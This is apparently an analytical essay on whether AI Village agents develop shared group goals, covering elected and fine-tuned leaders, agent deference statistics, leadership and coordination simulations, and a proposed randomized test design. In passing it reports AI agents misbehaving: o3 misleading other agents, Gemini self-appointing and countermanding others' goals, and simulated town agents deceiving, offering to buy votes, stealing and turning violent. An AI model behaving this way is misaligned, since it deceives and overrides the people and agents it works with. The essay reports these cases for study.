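They nevertheless held another election on the Friday, when the game was finished. DeepSeek won 9–0, with a vote from its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then chose a knowledge base about the Village as the next goal. The agents merged 40 entries covering Days 268 to 283, but at the end of the day the finished archive was stuck on DeepSeek's computer.

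The unanimous vote after three days of failed fixes could mean that the agents thought DeepSeek had led them well, or that they voted to agree with one another. One candidate voted for its rival, which suggests it wasn't pushing much of a preference of its own.

Agents in the Village defer to one another even without an election. According to AI Digest, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to 96 per cent of the other agents' requests and carried out 88 per cent, and the others seldom refused its requests. In their guest post for AI Digest, Kozobarich and Horwitz recall that Gemini appointed itself coordinator when the agents were trying to reduce global poverty, and sent messages such as "Your goal is countermanded". The January election may therefore have had more effect on whom the agents deferred to than on whether they deferred.

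Deference can explain why nobody is reported to have challenged the choice of a game, but it explains the repairs less well, because the agents repeatedly contradicted colleagues who had declared the game finished. They seem to have accepted another agent's choice of goal more readily than another agent's claim that the work was done.

### How four agents designed their leader

On 26 May 2026, staff asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 to fine-tune a leader by training an existing model further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. The leader would decide what the group worked on during the next goal, and how. Staff gave the agents access to Tinker, a service for training open models, and encouraged them to keep trying until they were happy with the result. The agents had to vote unanimously to keep a leader before it could take charge, according to the kickoff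 message reproduced by AI Digest.

AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, a staff analysis from July 2026, describes how the agents defined the leader's job. GPT-5.5 went first and proposed a manager that would do little more than delegate tasks and would have no vision of its own. Opus 4.7 then suggested training a very small model, such as Qwen3-8B, and immediately wrote ten scenarios with the replies it wanted from the leader. In one, the leader had to avoid forcing a consensus.

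Opus 4.7 soon forced the choice of a small model. Gemini suggested a larger one because it would perform better. Opus ignored the suggestion, assumed that the silent GPT-5.5 agreed with its own plan, and told Kimi that the group had nearly reached a consensus, which Kimi accepted. The group formally made the choice, but it came from one agent that acted early and another that rarely objected.

#### Why they chose such a small model

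A small model is quick and cheap to train, so it's easy to test many versions. AI Village agrees that this makes sense early on, but notes that the model still has to be capable enough for anyone to judge it. Staff hadn't asked the agents to save time or money, and suggest that training as assistants may lead the agents to do the smallest version of a task that a person might have meant, though agents in 2025 tended to choose the most ambitious version.

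The agents' general opinions about leadership don't explain the leader's design. When staff asked separate copies of the models what makes a good leader, Gemini recommended "Empowerment over Micromanagement" and GPT-5.5 also argued against micromanagement. The Village's agents had been running for dozens of hours, and AI Village wonders whether this history had given them simpler preferences. But the separate copies also had an easier task, since they only had to give an opinion, while the Village's agents had to produce training examples and a working model.

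#### From the small model to a copy of Kimi

The agents started with 35 examples, made up of Opus 4.7's ten scenarios and 25 excerpts from the Village's history. Staff note that training even a simple behaviour usually takes hundreds or thousands of examples. One early version of the leader was clean enough to submit, but in the Village it only thought about what to click and never found the tool for sending chat messages.

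The agents voted unanimously, though reluctantly, to submit the tenth version of the leader they had trained. GPT-5.5 insisted on telling staff about a known fault. The new leader then posted raw tool commands as chat messages, because it had learned what the commands looked like but not how to use them.

On the third day, Binksmith told the agents to stop training small models and use Kimi K2.6, the most capable model available to them. The agents instructed Kimi to answer as their ideal leader would, then trained another copy of Kimi on 22 of the answers. The trained copy was supposed to be concise, calm, attentive to evidence and inclined to build consensus, but willing to make reversible decisions. AI Village compares this to a style guide and asks whether putting the 22 answers in the prompt would have worked as well.

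Claude Opus 4.8, which joined that day, worked out why versions of the leader had been filling their test replies with placeholders. It noticed that the test prompt didn't include the leader's current goal. The team had previously blamed the training data. Adding one line with the goal raised one version's score from 0.793 to 0.927. Without a goal in its prompt, the leader had evidently not come up with a convincing one, although a test question gives a model much less opportunity to do so than a free week.

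The agents voted unanimously to keep the new version. It first got stuck watching a live image of its own screen on the Village's website, then proposed a toolkit to help agents work together. So the agents chose how their leader behaved, but staff had pushed them to use a model capable of leading.

### Village Pulse and how far the agents followed

On 1 June, staff replaced the temporary leader with a permanent version called Fine-Tuned Leader and asked it to lead "whatever project fits your vision". It could read its predecessor's notes. Within minutes it announced Village Pulse, a dashboard of statistics about the Village, such as how many messages each agent sent and who talked to whom.

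The choice may have come more from the previous week's work than from a broader vision. The toolkit already had functions for searching the Village's history, so a dashboard built from that history was an easy next step. The dashboard counted people in the chat as agents, so Binksmith, one of those people, appeared to be an unusually competitive model.

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.8 followed the leader. Opus 4.7, which had managed the most successful training runs, had moved to #rest. The figures in AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader* show that the relationship between the leader and its followers was one-sided.

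| Who made the request | Others agreed | Others carried it out | Number of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Tuned Leader | 100% | 99% | 111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no office | 97% | 86% | 155 |

The leader did what other agents asked only a third of the time, though they made just 12 requests. The comparison with Gemini suggests that the leader's position made agents more willing to help than usual. But the leader also named an owner for each task and said when the task would count as finished, and its followers were mostly newer models, so its position may not account for the whole difference.

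By Friday the agents had merged 60 changes into the project, and 392 automated tests exercised every line and branch of the code. The leader kept ordering them not to pause, search or stand by. That order came partly from staff, who had told the leader in the kickoff message to make sure the team didn't switch to "monitoring or waiting", according to AI Digest.

The agents didn't always obey that order. Opus 4.8 kept pausing and received several automatic reminders. Gemini 3.5 Flash finished tasks, then searched the chat for new instructions instead of finding something useful to do. An agent that wanted a good dashboard would have had less need to wait for orders. Kimi behaved similarly under different leaders. AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6* (2026) describes how, during the November census, it asked permission before starting new work and waited until someone gave it a "GO".

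But the team could also work without its leader. On the Friday, Fine-Tuned Leader was out of credits for about an hour, and the agents kept reviewing and merged about eight changes. This was the week's strongest sign of a shared aim. However, the agents still had earlier assignments and the staff's instruction to keep acting, and an hour is too short to tell whether they would have chosen new work for the project.

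The followers could replace the leader by a unanimous vote, but they never called a vote. AI Village suggests that the leader kept them too busy to reflect, and that their habit of seeking consensus kept them from voting out a leader trained to build consensus. The followers may also have been satisfied with the leader, since they praised it, but they praised nearly everything and would have praised a bad leader too.

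On 8 June, staff retired the leader and told the same four agents to organise an event. The agents began proposing formats almost at once, and AI Digest's long account of that week doesn't mention any further work on the dashboard.

### Elected leaders in a simulation

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, studied elections with many repeated runs. Their agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake, that grows back between harvests. In the version with elections and eight agents, four are candidates and four are voters, and each of up to six rounds works as follows:

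1. Each candidate proposes a policy for managing the resource, and the voters elect one candidate by simple plurality.
2. Every agent privately decides how much to harvest.
3. The winner, who alone sees the true figures, reports on the harvest, and the agents discuss it.
4. The remaining stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a fixed maximum. If the stock has fallen too low, the run ends.

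The largest equal harvest that still lets the stock recover fully is:

ψ = max((Sρ − M) / (kρ), 0)

S is the current stock, M the maximum, ρ the growth factor and k the number of agents. With a full stock of 100 units, an average growth factor of 2 and eight agents, each can take 6.25 units. Together they take 50, and the other 50 double to 100.

Each candidate has an assigned character, ranging from altruistic to competitive. Altruistic candidates put the group's reward above their own, while competitive ones try to do better than the others at their expense. Under a permanent competitive leader, groups of GPT-4o agents barely got past the first round, and the leader alone took about 35 units a round.

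Faulkner and colleagues ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups with elected leaders had 55.4 per cent higher social welfare (total harvest) and survived 128.6 per cent longer than groups without leaders. The elected groups also had a written policy, a report of the true harvest and four members with assigned characters, which the leaderless groups lacked, so voting alone doesn't explain these gains.

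Groups with elected leaders also had 16.7 per cent higher welfare on average than groups with permanent leaders, but some of the permanent leaders had been told to be selfish. Among GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, groups with a permanent leader who cared about the group scored 221, compared with 179 for groups with elected leaders. Elections helped mainly by protecting the group from a bad leader, since voters usually preferred candidates who favoured the group.

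The percentages don't apply to the Village, because the researchers set the goal in the simulation. Every agent knew that the resource had to last, and candidates could propose only how to achieve this. In the Village, DeepSeek and Fine-Tuned Leader chose the goal, and there is no agreed way to score whether a game was a better choice than a cookbook. The simulated agents could also gain by taking more than their share, while an agent in the Village that ignored the game had nothing obvious to gain. The simulated voters could replace a leader every round after seeing the results, whereas the followers in June needed all four votes to do so.

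The Village also has no comparable weeks without a leader. But the simulation suggests that electing a leader doesn't necessarily make agents deferential. In groups with one candidate of each character, Faulkner and colleagues found no significant difference between how often agents referred to competitive candidates, who rarely won, and how often they referred to candidates who favoured the group.

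### Whether a voted goal belongs to the group

By List and Pettit's standard, a goal chosen by vote can belong to a group. The January agents met more of this standard than the agents that built the Event Log, because they had a procedure for choosing what to work on. They also shared a way of judging whether the game worked, and they revised that judgement each time a validator found a fault. The agent that voted against DeepSeek was apparently expected to do its part like the others. Leaving the choice to one member doesn't matter much, since companies, which List and Pettit count as group agents, often let an executive choose projects.

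Even so, the game was probably DeepSeek's goal more than the group's. The agents chose their leader together, but there is no record that they weighed reasons for making a game or had a way to reject one. Staff had told them to let the leader choose, and DeepSeek chose a game, which is enough to explain why everyone worked on it. There would be a stronger case that the goal was the group's if DeepSeek had tried to abandon the game and the others had insisted on continuing. Instead, DeepSeek chose a new goal on the Friday, and the others went along with it.

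The case for Village Pulse is weaker because the followers never voted on the project. Under the staff's rule, they would have had to continue even if three of the four had wanted a different leader. List and Pettit are interested in this kind of gap between a group and its members. But staff wrote the rule, the leader chose the goal, and no follower is known to have disagreed with it.

The agents came closest to using such a procedure on their own initiative in the Friday election in January. GPT-5.1 had ruled that no vote was due until the following week, but they held one before taking up a new goal. However, their prompts probably still told them to elect a leader.

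## How to test whether the group had a goal of its own

A single week isn't enough to show whether the agents that voted again in January wanted a second election or were following an outdated prompt. Staff could have tested this by running the week several times, with the old prompt in some runs and a corrected one in others. They have tried similar comparisons on two other questions.

### One agent alone, and several that couldn't share

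AI Village's review of 2025 reports that single agents pursuing Village goals typically did about as well as the whole group. This is evidence that working together didn't help much, but it has little bearing on whether the group had a goal of its own. A group has several times as many working hours as a single agent, so it could match that agent's results and still spend half its time on a project of its own.

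Results could also be equal because the agents helped and hindered each other a lot, but the effects cancelled out. Kozobarich argues that many of the Village's failures arise only when the agents work together. Staff could use the solo runs to test her claim by reporting which failures disappeared, but the review describes only overall effectiveness. It omits which models and goals staff used, how many runs they made and how they judged effectiveness.

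The other comparison concerns the games contest of August 2025, in which agents announced in the chat which games they were beating. Other agents switched to those games and got higher totals than they would have alone. When staff repeated the goal without letting the agents share information in the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it found.

The copying stopped when the agents couldn't read one another's messages, which is good evidence that the chat affected what they chose. But it isn't evidence of a group-level goal, because copying a winning game raised an agent's own score, which was its assignment, and according to the review the sharing "backfired on the competition itself". The review doesn't give the number of repeats or the models for this comparison either. If staff ran only one or two repeats, the agents may have just found playable games early.

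### A guessing game with 600 groups

An experiment is much easier to repeat when the task is a simple game. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. Each agent picked a whole number from 0 to 50 without access to the other guesses or the size of its group. The only feedback after each round was whether the total was too high or too low.

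Suppose the target is 253. If all ten agents guess 25, the total is 250, and if they all guess 26, it is 260. Ten identical agents would go back and forth between these guesses. The group can succeed if seven guess 25 and three guess 26, but they have to split this way without discussing it.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

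One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its parts:

S = I(V_t ; V_t+1) − Σ I(X_k,t ; V_t+1)

V_t is the group's error in round t, its total minus the target. X_k,t is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. S is positive if the group's error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess gives alone. But if all ten guesses carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so a closely aligned group can score below zero.

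A positive score could come from lasting roles or only from agents reacting to the same feedback. To tell these apart, Riedl shuffled the data in two ways. The first swaps guesses among agents within a round, which keeps the total but destroys any roles, so a score that depends on complementary roles should drop. The second rearranges the rounds in blocks, which disrupts how the agents' guesses fit together over time.

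| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which pairs of agents showed significant synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whether three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Consistent differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

Synergy here means information that two agents' guesses provide only when combined. Groups whose agents thought about one another had the least synergy, but they had the clearest roles and the most predictable joint behaviour. Riedl concludes that only these groups combined distinct roles with a common direction. Neither synergy nor alignment predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts.

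The results also depend on the analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed steady trends over time, synergy appeared in the plain and persona groups but not in the groups whose agents thought about one another. When he instead used a baseline of simulated agents that only follow the feedback, the pattern reversed. Anyone applying such measures to the Village would need to choose the baseline before looking at the results.

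Like Riedl's agents, the Village's agents often share a goal and have to work out their own parts. But Riedl's agents were copies of one model, made one kind of decision and couldn't talk to each other. They were prompted to help the group, and those in the groups with the clearest roles were also instructed to complement one another. The experiment therefore shows how to detect a division of roles, but the roles served an assigned goal. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, a 2026 paper that discusses these results, argues for the thesis in its title. It holds that a team's better performance needs explaining and doesn't by itself prove that the team is more than the sum of its parts.

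### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation closer to the Village. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which built it. Ten agents live in a simulated town for 15 days, with lasting memories, more than 120 tools and access to news and the internet. They can pass laws by a 70 per cent vote. An agent dies if it runs out of energy, which it must buy with credits.

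The researchers ran five versions of the town with the same rules and roles but different models.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Violence, as the researchers rated it | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Medium | 15 |

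Akkil and colleagues ran each version "several times" and report that the broad outcomes were consistent. They don't give the number of runs, and their figures come from one representative run of each version, so the table can't show how much the outcomes vary by chance.

Models also behaved differently when they lived with other models. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in a town of only Grok agents, and in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. The researchers suggest that the better-behaved majority restrained them. However, all the agents in the Grok town died within four days, so its rate covers a short period of collapse, and the mixed town had only three Grok agents.

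#### Two possible shared projects

In the mixed town, a Claude agent called Lovely published a statistical study of the other agents' behaviour, with four predictions to check later. The study cited four earlier papers from the town, including one by Kade, the only other Claude agent. Akkil and colleagues call this a "self-organized two-agent research program". But the prompts explain much of it. They described scientific exploration as the richest calling in the town. Kade's instructions included betting publicly on predictions, and Lovely's included preserving the town's history. Lovely's citation of Kade's paper goes only slightly beyond these prompts.

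The survivors of the mixed town also tried to create a new member, called Lux. They passed a proposal, wrote a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux, who never appeared. This is a better candidate for a goal of the group's own, because no agent's role included replacing the dead and the survivors worked on it for several days. But the rules allowed agents to vote new members into existence, and the survivors argued in the letter that a fourth member would make the group more robust. Creating Lux could therefore have been a subgoal of staying alive, which the prompt had told every agent to do.

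Unlike the agents in the towns, those in the Village face no comparable threat of death and don't start with a profession or a written "north star". A joint effort to keep the group going would be more surprising from them.

#### Why coders should look at actions

The simulation also showed why a language model's reading of logs should be checked against other records. Akkil and colleagues had a model flag possible deception, then compared its flags with records of credits, votes and actions. They confirmed 39 of the 81 flags as deception and set aside 11 that belonged to declared experiments. The other 31 were false or impossible to check. In some cases the model had flagged an agent for truthfully reporting a theft.

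The agents' talk was also a poor guide to their actions. In the Grok town alone, agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two completed trades across all five towns. Someone who coded the Village's chat for shared goals would probably overcount them, because agents announce many more joint projects than they carry out.

### A design with repeated runs

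A better test would run the same free week in many copies of the Village, all started from the same point. Staff could copy the agents' memory files, accounts and shared repositories as they stood on one date. Every copy would keep what the agents had built up over more than a year, which a new group would lack. Each copy would need separate accounts, or agents in one run could find what another run had published.

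All the runs should use the same models and the same kickoff text, with no steering messages. A free week is the obvious choice, but a competitive goal would also be useful because any cooperation couldn't be attributed to the instructions. In August 2026, AI Village staff recalled that agents from all the model families had helped one another during the merchandise contest. More recent agents have sometimes agreed to collaborate and sometimes competed, and staff don't know why. Repeating one contest would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

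The researchers would then assign runs at random to some of these changes:

1. Turn off the chat from the start.
2. Clear every agent's memory file once a joint project is under way.
3. Remove the agent that proposed the project, or, in other runs, an agent chosen at random.
4. Block the project, for example by making its files read-only.
5. Assign an unrelated goal at the end of the week and record who returns to the project.

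Turning off the chat wouldn't isolate the agents, because they could still read one another's work in shared files and find old messages through the history search. Some runs should therefore close every channel, while others close the chat but leave shared files open. The second kind would also be useful for studying emergent cooperation, which AI Village staff say they can't track in the Village because its agents collaborate openly.

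The block also needs care. If it looks like a fault, the agents may spend the week documenting bugs, but if staff announce it, the agents may take the announcement as an instruction to stop. One solution is an automatic notice that the files are read-only, with no comment on whether to continue. Runs with an equally severe block on an assigned project would show how hard the same agents try when staff have chosen the goal.

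The rival explanations predict different results:

| Change | Instructions | Habits of individual models | Copying without a shared aim | Group-level goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat or shared files | Similar work continues | Similar work continues | Agents spread out over different projects | Joint work rarely starts |
| Cleared memories | Little change while the prompt stays the same | Little change | Work continues only if agents see others doing it | Agents recover the project from shared files and resume it |
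| Proposer removed | Work continues if the prompt calls for it | Work stops if it was that model's habit | Work continues for a while, then fades | Others take over the missing part |
| Project blocked | Agents choose another task that fits the prompt | Each agent returns to its usual activity | Agents follow whoever moves first | Agents look for another way to the same result |
| New goal assigned | Project stops | The habit reappears in the new work | Project stops once nobody mentions it | Several agents return to it when they can |

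Turning off communication can't distinguish copying from a group-level goal, because both depend on communication. Removing the agent that proposed the project, or blocking the project, is a more informative test. An obedient group might drop its own goal as soon as staff assign another, so stopping work on the project then would be weak evidence that the group never had a goal of its own.

People who don't know which changes a run received should code its logs. Chat messages would reveal that the chat was on, so coders could receive only each agent's actions and finished files, with messages and names removed from every run. Two people should code each run separately, using a definition of a joint project written in advance, such as one that requires three agents to make substantial contributions on at least two days. Other coders could then read the messages to find out who proposed the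 project and why others joined.

### Seven runs out of ten against two

An invented result shows how many runs such a test would need. Suppose a joint project arises in 7 of 10 runs with chat and in 2 of 10 without it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if chat makes no difference. It takes as given that 9 of the 20 runs produced a project. There are 167,960 ways to choose 9 runs from 20, and the number of ways that put at least seven of them in the chat group is:

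C(10,7) × C(10,2) + C(10,8) × C(10,1) + C(10,9) × C(10,0) = 5,400 + 450 + 10 = 5,860

Here C(10,7) is the number of ways to choose 7 runs from 10. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p is 11,720 / 167,960, or about 0.07. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though projects were more than three times as common with chat.

There are so few runs that a single judgement by the coders about what counts as a joint project could change the conclusion. If they decided that one of the two projects without chat was one agent's work, the split would be 7 to 1 and p would fall to 0.02.

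If chat raised the chance of a project from 20 to 70 per cent, a test with ten runs with chat and ten without would give a significant result only about 43 per cent of the time. With twenty of each, that would rise to about 85 per cent. Detecting smaller effects would take many more runs. Adding agents to each run doesn't solve the problem, because agents that influence one another aren't independent observations.

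The later changes need even more runs, because they can only be made once a project has started. Twenty runs with chat would produce about 14 projects, which the researchers would have to split among a removal, a block and no change. If they tested all five changes separately at the 0.05 level, they would have up to about a 23 per cent chance of at least one false positive, so they should name one main comparison in advance.

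Forty week-long runs would cost roughly $92,000, which is substantial but not prohibitive. This estimate is based on Binksmith's June 2026 figure of about $10,000 a month for the Village's computing and infrastructure, with over 15 agents running 20 hours a week. Groups of four agents would cost much less, but they might also be less likely to start a project together.

### What the released data can show without new runs

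AI Digest's dataset already contains much of the evidence about whether projects lasted. It includes about 37,000 computer sessions, each with its goal. A researcher could label which project each session served and calculate how much time each agent spent on work that nobody had assigned. The sessions would show whether several agents kept returning to the Event Log after the free week ended, even if they had stopped discussing it.

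A researcher could also form a hypothesis about the group's aims from half of the roughly 45 goal periods and test it on the other half. However, the periods aren't independent, because many of the same agents and notes carry over from one to the next.

Staff also made rough versions of some of the proposed changes. They removed agents, split the chat into rooms and changed the software, and the dataset records the dates. One could check whether other agents took over a project when its proposer left. But staff didn't choose these changes at random. For example, they retired o3 because it misled the others, so work might have improved after it left even if nobody took over its role. The data contain no week in which staff cleared every memory or closed every channel for comparison.

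Researchers should date events by timestamp, because the rule the agents worked out for the day count conflicts with AI Digest's description of the dataset. AI Digest writes there that the count skips most weekends.

When AI Village announced the release, it recommended using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to answer questions with the data. Claude Code can search far more text than a person could read, but the false flags in Emergence World suggest that people should check a sample of its labels against the screenshots.

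No outside researchers are known to have reported findings from the dataset so far, although its page listed 1,448 downloads in a month. AI Village has asked researchers to report null results privately so that others can avoid dead ends. Publishing them would be more useful here, because a careful search that found no lasting group project would be evidence against a group goal. AI Village staff have also compared the Village with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but they acknowledge that they chose the matching episodes in hindsight.
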